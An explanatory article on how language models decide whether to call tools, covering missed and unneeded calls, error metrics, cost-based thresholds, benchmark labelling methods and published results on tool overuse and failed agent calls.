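# When language models call tools: missed calls, unneeded calls and the limits of prompting

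## How a model calls a tool, and the two ways it goes wrong

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On its own it can only produce text, so it cannot look up today's weather, query a company's database or send an email. It is also unreliable at some tasks, such as multiplying long numbers. Developers therefore connect models to software tools such as search engines, calculators and a company's internal programming interfaces (APIs). To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is text in a fixed format. Other software recognises the call, executes it and returns the result to the model.

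Users seldom say whether a request needs a tool, so the model has to decide each time, and it can go wrong in two ways. In a missed call, also known as under-triggering, the model answers without a tool although it needed one. In a spurious call, the model calls a tool when it shouldn't. A spurious call is redundant if the tool is suitable but the model could have answered reliably without it, and irrelevant if none of the available tools can help. Making a model call tools more or less often is fairly easy, but doing so usually reduces one error and increases the other.

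### One request from start to finish

Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a guide to the company's open-source library for running language models, gives the example of a user asking a chatbot for the temperature in Paris. The developer has supplied one tool for temperature and another for wind speed. The library converts each tool into a short description: its name, its purpose, and the name and type of each argument (a value the tool takes as input). The model reads this description, not the tool's code. The descriptions go into the context, which is all the text the model reads before it writes, along with the developer's instructions and the user's message. A template that Anthropic has published for its Claude models is similar, with instructions on format followed by the tool definitions and then the developer's own prompt.

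As the model writes its response, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step, and the software picks one. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, is to pick the most probable. The first token determines whether the model calls a tool or gives an ordinary answer, because a call opens with a marker called the trigger token. Many models write some reasoning first, so for them this choice comes later. In the Paris example, the model produces the opening marker, the name of the temperature tool, the arguments "Paris, France" and "celsius", and a closing marker. The user had mentioned neither France nor Celsius; the model inferred both, the second from an instruction to use local units.

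Nothing has run yet. A parser, a program that searches the model's raw output for calls, has to find this one and extract the name and arguments. vLLM is a widely used program for serving models, and its documentation, *Tool Calling*, describes the default arrangement, in which the model writes freely and a parser suited to that model's format looks for calls afterwards. A malformed call can therefore fail during parsing. If the parser succeeds, the application runs the function, gets the answer "22" and appends it to the conversation. The model then reads the updated conversation and writes that it is 22°C in Paris.

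Longer tasks repeat the cycle. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop in which the application runs tools and returns the results as long as the model's responses contain calls. The model therefore decides whether to call a tool on every turn, and an agent that takes fifty steps has fifty chances to make either error.

### Counting the errors

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ASA*, treat the decision as a yes-or-no event that the parser defines. In their tests a call has happened if the opening marker appears anywhere in the output, and they check separately whether the call is well formed. Setting that event against whether the request needed a tool gives four outcomes. The table shows them for an invented set of 200 requests, of which 80 need a tool. (Need depends on the model as well as the request: one that multiplies six-digit numbers reliably has no need of a calculator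 for them.)

| | Model calls a tool | Model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Request needs a tool (80) | 60 correct calls | 20 missed calls |
| Request needs no tool (120) | 30 spurious calls | 90 correct direct answers |

Recall is the share of requests needing a tool on which the model calls one, here 60 out of 80, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of requests needing no tool on which it calls one, here 30 out of 120, or 25%. Together these two rates are the model's operating point. Precision is the share of calls that were needed, here 60 out of 90, or 67%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals twice the correct calls divided by the sum of twice the correct calls, the unneeded calls and the missed calls, here 120/(120 + 30 + 20), or 0.71.

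Precision and F1 depend on the share of requests that need a tool, which makes them hard to compare across tests. Suppose the same model, with the same recall and false-positive rate, is given 200 requests of which only 20 need a tool. It now makes 15 correct calls and 45 unneeded ones, so precision drops to 25% and F1 to 0.38.

F1 also overrates models that call tools too readily, because it ignores correct direct answers. Wang and colleagues use it as their main measure, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters scores 0.18 in their baseline condition. Half the requests in that test need a tool, so a program that called one every time would score 0.67. Reporting recall together with the false-positive rate is therefore more informative.

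### Four things that go by the name of hallucination

Researchers often call the second error "hallucination", and Wang and colleagues describe a "recall-hallucination trade-off". But "hallucination" has at least four meanings in research on tool use, and not all of them concern this trade-off.

The first is a call the model should not have made. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) counts any call as a hallucination when no listed tool is suitable, and counts making no call as correct. *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) includes calls to tools unrelated to the task and "timing" hallucinations, in which a model repeats a call with the same inputs and gets the same output.

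A second meaning is a call to a tool that does not exist. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, gives the example of a model that has a tool for deleting files but calls an imaginary one for wiping the disk. This meaning overlaps with the first when no real tool would have been suitable. But if a suitable tool was available and the model got its name wrong, the model was right to call a tool and only made the call incorrectly. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, test for both kinds of call at once by removing the one suitable tool for each request, leaving either no tools or a single irrelevant one. A model that declined every request would get a perfect score, so the test can't measure missed calls.

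A model can also invent the arguments it passes to a tool. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, classes these errors as "tool calling" hallucinations, as distinct from "tool selection" ones. They can do a lot of damage unnoticed. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory analytics system in which a user asked about defects at a bonding station. The model called the right tool with a plausible but made-up identifier, the database returned no rows, and the model reported that the station's quality was excellent. In a follow-up experiment with 72 calls, the model fabricated 43% of the identifiers. Calling the tool was still the right decision in the bonding station case, and a more cautious model would not have served the user any better.

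The fourth meaning involves missed calls, so it falls on the opposite side of the trade-off from the first. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) lists "tool bypass" as one of five types of hallucination, in which the model skips the tool and makes up its output. Making a model more eager to call tools should reduce this kind of hallucination and increase the first kind, so a claim that a method "reduces tool hallucination" means little unless readers know which kind was counted. The trade-off concerns the first kind, spurious calls, which include calls to imaginary tools when no real one fits.

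### Eagerness and discrimination

Signal detection theory, developed in the 1950s to describe radar operators and other observers, explains why the two errors are linked. We can think of each request as producing a score inside the model, which is higher when the request looks more like one that needs a tool. The model calls a tool when the score passes a threshold. Requests that need a tool tend to score higher than the rest, but the two groups' scores overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Lowering the threshold reduces missed calls but inevitably adds unneeded ones.

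To put numbers on this, let the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, with a standard deviation of 1. Centre the group that needs no tool on 0 and the group that needs one on d. With a threshold at c,

recall = Φ(d − c) and false-positive rate = Φ(−c),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below x. The threshold c sets eagerness: a lower c means more calls of both kinds. The distance d is discrimination, or how well the model's tendency to call separates the two groups. The invented model above, with its recall of 75% and false-positive rate of 25%, has a d of about 1.35 and a threshold halfway between the groups. The next table moves its threshold and then, in the last row, replaces it with a model whose d is 2.

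| Model and setting | Correct calls (of 80) | Spurious calls (of 120) | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1.35, never calls | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| d = 1.35, cautious | 42 | 12 | 53% | 10% |
| d = 1.35, halfway | 60 | 30 | 75% | 25% |
| d = 1.35, eager | 73 | 60 | 91% | 50% |
| d = 1.35, always calls | 80 | 120 | 100% | 100% |
| d = 2, halfway | 67 | 19 | 84% | 16% |

The first five rows lie on a single curve, with never calling at one end and always calling at the other. vLLM has a setting for each end, with "none" forbidding calls and "required" forcing at least one. Only the last row improves on the halfway setting in both columns, and it lies on a different curve. The area under a curve (AUC) is a common summary of it, and equals the chance that a randomly chosen request that needs a tool scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Random scores give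 an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The two models here have AUCs of 0.83 and 0.92.

Real scores need not follow bell curves, and a change to a prompt or to training can shift eagerness and discrimination at once. The two are still distinct, and the difference matters when judging a proposed fix. If recall and the false-positive rate rise together, the fix may only have lowered the threshold. A model that rarely calls tools can also be poor at judging when one is needed. The small model in Wang and colleagues' baseline called a tool on 11.5% of the requests that needed one and on 14.6% of those that did not, so it had no useful discrimination.

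In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 500 requests to describe people, places and other entities taken from real chat logs. They scored the answers for factual accuracy with web search forbidden, with search compulsory, and with the model free to choose. When free to choose, the models ranged from Mistral 3.1 24B, which never searched, to Llama 3.2 3B, which always did. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search and 0.86 when it had to search every time. Given the choice, it searched on 32% of requests and scored 0.85, no better than never searching. If it had searched only where searching turned out to improve the answer, it would have searched on 39% of requests and scored 0.94. GPT-5.5 therefore made roughly the right number of calls, but on the wrong requests. Some of that gap in scores can't be closed, because picking the better of two results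 after seeing both also takes advantage of random variation between them.

*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest early demonstration of eagerness on its own. It trained GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, on text with tool calls inserted wherever the result helped predict the words that followed. Under greedy decoding, the trained model called a tool only when the trigger token was the most probable next token. This happened on only 40.3% of items in T-REx, a set of statements with a missing fact, and 8.5% of items in WebQuestions, a set of factual questions.

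So Schick and colleagues let the model start a call whenever the trigger token was among the k most probable tokens, without changing the model's weights. The call rates rose to 82.8% and 99.3% with k at 3, and to 98.1% and 100% with k at 10, the value they used in their main experiments.

At k = 1, the model tended to skip the tool on facts it already knew. It got 44.3% of the T-REx items right where it made no call, against 34.9% across the whole set with tools switched off. It lost this selectivity at k = 3, where it got only 29.0% of the items without a call right. Overall accuracy still rose between k = 1 and k = 10, from 47.8% to 53.5% on T-REx and from 19.3% to 26.3% on WebQuestions. Calling the tool nearly every time is close to the best policy on such a test, because the model could not answer most of the questions alone and the scoring did not penalize needless calls. Schick and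 colleagues list the neglect of tool costs among the method's limitations.

### When a call is worth making

How eager a model ought to be depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that a request needs a tool, C_missed the cost of a missed call and C_spurious the cost of a spurious one, and count correct decisions as free. Calling does harm only if the request needed no tool, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_spurious. Answering directly does harm only if the request did need one, at an expected cost of p × C_missed. Calling is the cheaper choice when

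(1 − p) × C_spurious < p × C_missed,

which rearranges to

p > C_spurious / (C_spurious + C_missed).

If the two errors are equally bad, the model should call a tool whenever it more likely than not needs one. This rule assumes that a needed tool will work. Wu and colleagues drop that assumption and weigh the drawbacks of a call against the expected improvement, which may be zero if a search finds nothing useful.

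A pharmacist asks an assistant whether a new prescription is safe for a patient whose record a tool can read. An unneeded lookup wastes about a second, but a missed one could put the patient in hospital. If the missed call is 99 times as bad as the unneeded one, the threshold is 1/100, so the model should check the record even when it probably doesn't need to. The opposite can hold for a banking assistant with a tool that transfers money. Suppose a customer remarks that they really ought to pay their sister back. If the model wrongly holds off, the customer has to ask again, but if it calls the tool when the customer was only thinking aloud, it sends money without being asked. If that unneeded call is 99 times as bad as the missed one, the threshold is 99/100. One assistant may have both kinds of tool, so a single threshold for the whole model will be wrong for at least one of them.

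Benchmark scoring also sets a threshold for calling a tool. Xu and colleagues award 20 points for a completed task, subtract 1 for each unnecessary call (up to 10) and subtract 10 for a hallucination. If missing a call means failing the task, a redundant call risks 1 point to save 20, so under the rule a model should call whenever the probability that the call is needed is above 1/21, about 5%. An irrelevant call loses 11 points, 1 for being unnecessary and 10 for being a hallucination, which raises the threshold to 11/31, about 35%. A model tuned to this score would learn to call suitable tools freely and to be much more cautious with doubtful ones.

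A mediocre ability to tell which requests need a tool is also less useful when one kind of error is much worse than the other. Suppose that, in the invented set of 200 requests, a missed call carries a penalty of 10 and an unneeded call a penalty of 1. Always calling gives a total penalty of 120. At its best threshold, the model with a d of 1.35 reduces the total only to about 107, and it still calls a tool on more than three-quarters of the requests that need none. The model with a d of 2 reduces the total to about 78.

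## Deciding whether a call was needed

To calculate recall or a false-positive rate, researchers must first sort the requests into those that need a tool and those that don't. The invented set of 200 requests came already sorted, but sorting real requests is the hardest part of the measurement, and two reasonable methods can give the same model very different error rates. Some benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) give each request one label that applies to every model. Some researchers instead check how well a particular model does without the tool, or whether the tool improves its answer.

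### One label for every model

A test can most safely label a call as unneeded when it offers the model only tools that can't help. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), the standard benchmark for tool calling, has a category of such tests called irrelevance detection. In the first item, the user asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5 metres, and the only function available calculates body mass index. Hardly anyone would dispute that any call here is an error.

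But this category detects only irrelevant calls, because a model with no suitable tool can't miss a call or make a redundant one. As in Yin and colleagues' test, a model that never calls a tool gets a perfect score, so the score means little without BFCL's other categories, in which a suitable function is available and the model has to call it correctly. The check also doesn't assess what the model does instead of calling, so a model that correctly answers 25 square metres gets the same credit as one that answers 50.

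Huang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *MetaTool Benchmark for Large Language Models*, tried to cover both missed and unneeded calls. They generated the requests that need a tool, such as summarising a YouTube video, by prompting ChatGPT and GPT-4 with descriptions of the plugins then available in ChatGPT. They took the requests that need no tool from existing collections of common-sense questions and general instructions. They checked both groups by hand, and the resulting test has 1,040 requests. The model reads an explanation of why tools are useful and answers "yes" or "no" to whether it needs one, without calling any.

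The models that Huang and colleagues tested are long out of date, but one result shows why a test needs both requests that require a tool and requests that don't. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the F1 score of Vicuna-13B, an open model, from 42% to 68%, but lowered its accuracy from 61% to 55%. With the examples, the model answered that a tool was needed for almost every request. The published figures imply that recall rose from 28% to 97% and the false-positive rate from about 6% to about 86%.

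Asking a model a yes-or-no question about calling a tool is also a doubtful substitute for watching what it does. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked four open models such a question, then let them answer the original request with a tool available. Asking first changed the models' decisions about calling the tool on 18% to 49% of arithmetic problems and 21% to 35% of factual questions, compared with giving them the request directly. Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" for every factual question and then never searched, although it had searched on 27% of them without the preliminary question.

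Huang and colleagues test separately for irrelevant calls by having the model pick from a list that lacks the right tool. They also removed the tools most similar to it, so the remaining tools were poor matches, much as in BFCL. Seven of the eight models correctly declined to pick a tool less than 7% of the time, while ChatGPT did so half the time. *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (2025) adds human-reviewed cases to their benchmark, including some in which the required tool is missing, but it still uses the same labels for every model.

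Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) built *When2Call* to test close mismatches, which are harder. They started from BFCL questions and used a language model to keep only those that need live information, a database or a specialised program. They left some questions unchanged, so that a call was correct. In others they removed a detail that the tool requires, so that the model should ask the user for it. They also generated related questions that the tool can't answer, such as a question about grades for a model with a database of student records. The model should reply to these that it can't help. Each question comes with four ready-made responses: a tool call, a follow-up question, an admission that the model can't answer, and a direct answer. The model's choice is the response it gives the highest probability, which one of the scores adjusts for length.

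The extra choices reveal errors that BFCL can't. xLAM 7B, an open model specialised in tool calling, avoided a call on 80% of BFCL's irrelevance items, the best result among the open models that Ross and colleagues tested. On the When2Call questions that no tool could answer, it avoided a call 76% of the time but admitted only 13% of the time that it couldn't answer. In most of the remaining cases it asked the user for more details, which wouldn't have helped, or made up an answer.

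When2Call also separates a model's eagerness to call from its ability to tell when a call is right. Llama 3.1 70B called the tool on over 99% of the questions where a call was right, 95% of those where it should have asked for a missing detail, and 80% of those that no tool could answer. For Qwen 2.5 72B the three figures were 86%, 34% and 37%. If we pool the questions on which a call was wrong and apply the bell-curve model from the previous section, d is about 1.6 for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen. The two models were therefore about equally good at telling the questions apart, but Llama called far more readily.

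When2Call can't detect redundant calls because Ross and colleagues chose questions for which a direct answer is always wrong. They removed arithmetic because a model can often do it alone. They acknowledge this limitation. Some labels are also debatable. Ross and colleagues checked 50 of the questions meant to be unanswerable and found flaws in nine, three of which a model could partly answer without a tool. A benchmark question about tree growth in Yellowstone National Park shows how this can happen, since an exact forecast needs a specialised tool but "a moderate amount" is a partial answer.

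*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses When2Tool, a benchmark of 2,700 tasks at three levels of difficulty. Without tools, models can mostly solve the easy tasks and almost never the hard ones, while most models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail on the medium ones. The researchers confirmed these levels by running every task without tools. Easy tasks can therefore reveal unneeded calls, and hard tasks can reveal missed ones. The medium tasks matter most for judging a model's decisions, but whether they need a call depends on the model, so a single label can't be right for every model.

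### Labels that depend on the model

Cheng and colleagues labelled the problems separately for each model. They ran four open models on every problem ten times without tools, at a temperature of 0.7, a setting at which answers can vary between runs. If a model got a problem wrong even once, they labelled that problem as needing a tool for that model. They then ran the models with a tool available, using greedy decoding, and recorded whether each model called it.

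The experiments used 4,000 arithmetic problems, from two-number sums to long chains of operations, with a calculator as the tool. They also used a search engine with the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The labels for whether a call was needed differed a great deal between models. On the same arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B needed the calculator for 14% and Llama-3.2-3B for 52%.

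Cheng and colleagues report a mismatch rate, the share of all requests on which the model made either error. On arithmetic, it ranged from 26.5% for Qwen3-4B to 54.0% for Llama-3.2-3B. All four models fell between 30.8% and 41.8% on TruthfulQA. The table below converts the paper's counts into recall and false-positive rates and adds the d that these rates imply under the bell-curve model.

| Subject and model | Requests needing a tool | Recall | False-positive rate | d | Mismatch rate |
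|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen3-8B | 14% | 76% | 45% | 0.8 | 41.7% |
| Arithmetic, Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 15% | 0.5 | 26.5% |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 26% | 14% | 0.4 | 38.5% |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.2-3B | 52% | 25% | 31% | −0.2 | 54.0% |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 32% | 18% | 0.5 | 31.1% |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen3-4B | 31% | 40% | 34% | 0.2 | 41.8% |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 43% | 21% | 0.6 | 30.8% |
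| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 27% | 26% | 17% | 0.3 | 32.8% |

Which error is more common depends on both the model and the subject. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made 1,526 redundant calls and missed only 140, whereas Llama-3.2-3B made 600 redundant calls and missed 1,559. On TruthfulQA, however, Qwen3-8B made 108 redundant calls and missed 146. Qwen3-4B's errors were mostly missed calls on arithmetic and mostly redundant calls on TruthfulQA. Telling Qwen3-8B to call tools less often would therefore reduce its main error on arithmetic but increase its main error on factual questions.

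These counts partly reflect how many requests of each kind there were. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-4B made more unneeded calls than it missed needed ones, but only because more than two-thirds of the questions needed no search. It missed 60% of the calls it needed and made a call on 34% of the questions where it didn't need one. The rate of missed calls was higher than the rate of unneeded calls in every case except Qwen3-8B on arithmetic.

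Discrimination was poor throughout. The best d in the table is 0.8, well below the 1.35 of the invented model in the previous section. Llama-3.2-3B has a negative d on arithmetic because it used the calculator more often on problems it could reliably solve than on those it couldn't. Changing only how readily it calls the tool would not fix that.

Like precision and F1, the mismatch rate can mislead because it depends on the share of requests that need a tool. A model that never called a tool would have a mismatch rate equal to that share. In seven of the eight rows, this would be lower than the model's actual rate, and for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic it would be 14% instead of 42%. A lower mismatch rate doesn't make never calling a good policy, because the rate gives a needless calculator call the same weight as a wrong answer, and few users would consider them equally bad.

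How strict is the ten-run rule? If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each run, and the runs are independent, the probability that N runs include at least one failure is

1 − p^N.

Under the ten-run rule, a problem that a model solves 95% of the time has a 40% chance of counting as one that needs a tool. The chance would be 23% with five runs and 54% with 15. With enough runs, every problem the model sometimes gets wrong would count as needing a tool.

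Cheng and colleagues found that going from five runs to 15 raised the average share of requests counted as needing a tool from 26.2% to 34.7% on arithmetic and from 22.5% to 31.4% on TruthfulQA. Changing the temperature between 0.5 and 0.9 made less difference. The boundary is therefore partly a matter of choice. The right choice depends on how serious an error would be, since a 5% failure rate may be fine for a pub quiz but unacceptable for a drug dose.

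Still, the number of runs can't explain the largest errors. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, going from ten runs to 15 raises the share of problems that need a tool from 14.4% to 16.3%, or about 76 more problems. Even if the model had called the calculator on all of them, its false-positive rate would fall only from 45% to about 43%.

Another problem is that the labels come from runs with random sampling, while the calls come from greedy decoding. A model might fail once in ten random runs on a problem that it solves under greedy decoding. Skipping the calculator would then do no harm, but it would count as a missed call.

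### Whether the tool would have helped

A model can need help that the tool doesn't provide. Wu and colleagues, whose study of web search came up in the previous section, therefore distinguish need from utility. A model needs help with a request if it scores poorly without the tool. For their descriptions of people, places and other entities, the score is the share of factual claims that are correct, and a score below about 0.9 counts as a need. An answer with one false claim out of eight would qualify. Utility is the change that the tool makes:

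utility = score with the tool − score without it.

Wu and colleagues' measure of a call's usefulness can be positive, zero or negative. In one of their tests, Llama 3.2 3B had to square 1,000 very large numbers. It got them all wrong without a calculator, so it needed help every time. It also got them all wrong with the calculator, because it failed to use the tool properly or to use the result. Every call was therefore useless by Wu and colleagues' measure, though Cheng and colleagues' rule would count a call on each of these problems as correct.

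Some calls make the answer worse. Without search, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B described "Sky Blue" as a colour and got full marks for accuracy. With search, it read several pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and wrote about football, which lowered its score to 0.58. On a set of 314 short factual questions, requiring GPT-5.5 to search lowered its score from 0.65 to 0.57. When Llama 3.2 3B had to use a calculator on word problems with large numbers, it corrected 10 answers but made 219 correct answers wrong.

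Utility also depends on the particular tool. Wu and colleagues repeated the entity test on GPT-OSS-120B with four search engines. Searching improved the answer on 269 to 307 of the same 500 requests, depending on the engine.

The last part of their framework is affordability, which covers cases where the model can't make every useful call. With a budget of K calls, the ideal policy uses them on the K requests with the largest positive utility. Wu and colleagues give the model a budget of $10,000 and vary the price of a call. At $25 a call, it can afford 400 searches for 500 requests. They then compare the total gain from the model's first K calls with the ideal policy's total. All the models fall short of the ideal. This comparison is severe, because the ideal policy ranks all 500 requests after seeing the results, while the model receives them one at a time and can't save a call for a later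 request that would benefit more.

The next table gives Wu and colleagues' results for the entity test without a budget. They compare each model's own choices with two fixed policies, always searching and never searching, and with a hindsight optimum, which searches only where searching turned out to raise the score. The table adds a less demanding comparison, which is the average score a model would get if it made the same number of searches on randomly chosen requests. This equals the never-search score plus the share of requests searched times the difference between the always-search and never-search scores.

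| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Own choice (share searched) | Same number at random | Hindsight optimum (share searched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.85 | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.66 | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.76 | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.81 | 0.87 (60%) |
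| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.78 | 0.85 (59%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.70 | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.70 | 0.83 (57%) |

No model scored higher when it chose whether to search than when it always searched, so on this test the benefit of letting a model choose was the money and time saved by searching less. GPT-OSS-120B got almost three-quarters of the possible improvement from 30% of the searches, clearly better than random choice. GPT-5.5 did no better than random choice overall, but its average scores for always and never searching differed by only 0.01, so it had little room to improve. It did beat random choice on the short factual questions, where searching tended to lower its score. It searched on 49% of them and scored 0.66, against about 0.61 for the same number of searches at random.

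The loss appears much larger, 0.09 for GPT-5.5, when measured against the hindsight optimum, but part of that gap comes from the random variation mentioned in the previous section. For example, if a model answers correctly 80% of the time with or without a useless tool, and the two answers are independent, at least one will be right 96% of the time. The hindsight optimum would then be 16 points above the model's accuracy, even though the tool doesn't help.

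The same happens with graded scores. If searching makes no real difference to a request, and scores with and without it follow the same bell curve with standard deviation σ, the better of two independent scores will exceed the mean by σ/√π on average, or about 0.56σ. A σ of 0.16 would produce all of GPT-5.5's gap. As a rough guide to what is plausible, the score for an answer with ten claims, each with an independent 85% chance of being correct, has a σ of about 0.11, which would produce a gap of 0.06.

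The calculation simplifies how errors occur in real answers. Errors in one answer tend to occur together, which raises σ, while a model that knows some entities perfectly and others hardly at all will vary less on each. The calculation therefore shows that noise could account for a good part of the gap, but not how much it does. GPT-5.5's results are especially prone to noise because Wu and colleagues had to run it at a temperature of 1. They ran the open models at 0, where repeated runs should give much the same answer, though irrelevant search results could still make an uncertain answer better or worse. A simple check would be to generate two answers without search and take the better one each time, since any gain from that can't be due to the tool.

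The scoring adds further error. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, splits each answer into claims, checks them against the web, and marks uncertain ones as false. This could matter a good deal because 238 of the 500 entities have no Wikipedia page. An answer with no checkable claims scores 0, so a truthful "I have never heard of this person" scores as badly as an invented biography. Because GPT-4o relies on web search, it may also confirm claims more easily when the model copied them from the web, which would make searching look more useful than it is.

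Wu and colleagues asked three people to review the judge's verdicts on 100 answers. Two of them agreed with more than 99% of the verdicts and the third with 92%. The researchers warn against reading much into this, because the first two reviewers rarely objected and the third's objections overlapped with theirs hardly more than expected by chance. The calculator tests avoid this problem because a program can compare the model's number with the correct one.

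## How often current models make each error, and what it costs

### Unneeded calls

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models for redundant tool calls on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Each model first answered every problem eight times without tools. A problem counted as easy for a model that answered it correctly at least four times, and as hard otherwise. Each model then answered every problem another eight times with tools available, and could choose whether to use them. The table gives the results for the six models accessed through commercial APIs.

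| Model | Easy, without tools | Easy, with tools | Calls per easy problem | Hard, without tools | Hard, with tools | Calls per hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3% | 95.0% | 0.10 | 11.2% | 17.0% | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0% | 86.5% | 0.86 | 11.9% | 62.9% | 0.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.0% | 72.8% | 0.44 | 23.4% | 68.5% | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.3% | 94.2% | 0.98 | 9.0% | 20.1% | 1.26 |
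| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 79.7% | 0.68 | 16.9% | 52.8% | 0.69 |
| GLM-4.6 | 95.2% | 90.2% | 0.09 | 26.1% | 54.5% | 0.10 |

With tools available, five of the six models did worse on easy problems and all six did better on hard ones. The number of calls hardly changed with difficulty, averaging 0.53 on an easy problem and 0.58 on a hard one. Claude Haiku 4.5 made fewer calls on the problems that were hard for it. Some small open models did much worse with tools. Llama 3.2 3B's score fell from 89% to 39% on easy problems and from 23% to 9% on hard ones.

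Part of each change could be regression to the mean. A model gets some problems right or wrong by chance, and sorting by score puts the lucky ones in the easy group and the unlucky ones in the hard group. In a second round, the easy group's scores would therefore fall and the hard group's would rise, even if nothing else changed.

We can put a limit on this effect if we assume that the runs are independent and that the same eight runs determined both the sorting and the baseline score. In the worst case for the easy group, every wrong answer came from problems that the model almost never solves but got right by luck in four of the eight runs. A second round without tools would then double the error rate, from 0.7% to 1.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 2.0% to 4.1% for Gemini 3. Their error rates with tools were 5.0% and 13.5%, so luck explains little of the drop in accuracy.

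The limit is looser for hard problems. In the worst case, every correct answer came from problems that the model nearly always solves but happened to get right only three times out of eight. A second round could then multiply the score by 8/3, to about 30% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Gemini 3. Gemini 3 scored 63% with tools, so most of its gain is real. GPT-5.2 scored 17% with tools, and regression alone could produce its gain.

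It is less clear that the calls themselves caused the losses on easy problems. Zeng and colleagues suggest that needless calls clutter the context and disrupt the model's reasoning. But GPT-5.2 lost 4.3 points on easy problems while making only one call per ten problems. If the calls caused the whole loss, at least 40% of them must have turned a right answer into a wrong one. GLM-4.6 gained 28 points on hard problems, also with one call per ten problems, but calls on a tenth of the problems can add at most 10 points. Regression to the mean may account for the rest, or the tool descriptions may have changed how the models answered even when they made no call.

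In a second experiment, Zeng and colleagues avoided the sorting problem almost entirely by running each maths problem 1,024 times without tools. The problems came from GSM8K and from AIME, a school competition with much harder problems. Access to tools made Qwen3-8B less accurate on problems it could solve more than about 80% of the time alone. When it had tools, it averaged 2.2 calls on problems it could solve alone nearly every time, yet often made no call on those it could solve alone less than 20% of the time.

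Zeng and colleagues also report that, on BFCL's irrelevance tests, the leading models correctly made no call on 80.2% of requests on average, and the open models on 62.5%. Their false-positive rates were about 20% and 38%. These figures describe early 2026, and developers have since replaced most of the models.

A redundant call does little harm on a short maths problem, but redundant calls can do more harm in longer tasks. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (armincat, 2026) describes a trial in which the company Funnel randomly assigned each task for its internal data agent to one of two models. GLM-5.2, an open model, averaged 7.8 seconds per response, against 18.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. But GLM-5.2 made 66% more tool calls, and its tasks took 14% longer overall.

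GLM-5.2 executed the same successful database query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another. In one of these runs, the tool displayed only the first 20 rows of the result, and the model kept repeating the query to get the rest. The article attributes much of the problem to the surrounding software, which had unclear tool descriptions and no safeguard against repeated calls. Claude Opus 4.8 coped with most of the same flaws.

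### Calls that contradict the environment

Coding agents often choose a suitable tool but make a false assumption about the files or software it will act on, such as that a file exists or a Python module is available. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) counted such calls in 4,398 recorded runs of SWE-agent, a system in which a language model tries to fix problems in software projects. Two of the researchers checked each suspected case against the state of the project at that point in the run.

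They confirmed 9,595 of these calls, about 8% of all calls, in 1,931 of the runs. At least one occurred in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. Failed runs were longer, with about 30 calls each compared with 16, so they had more opportunities for an error. The rates per call were closer, at 8.2% in failed runs and 6.2% in successful ones.

Most of these calls were needed. The agent usually did have to open a file or import a module, and only had the path or name wrong. In 30% of the cases that Shan and colleagues traced, it never made a working version of the call. When it did, it took a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens. Shan and colleagues also built a program that checks a call's assumptions before the call runs. On 79 affected tasks, the program reduced running time by 15.8% and token use by 11.8%, while the agent solved about as many tasks as before. Those savings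 give a rough idea of how much time and how many tokens the errors waste.

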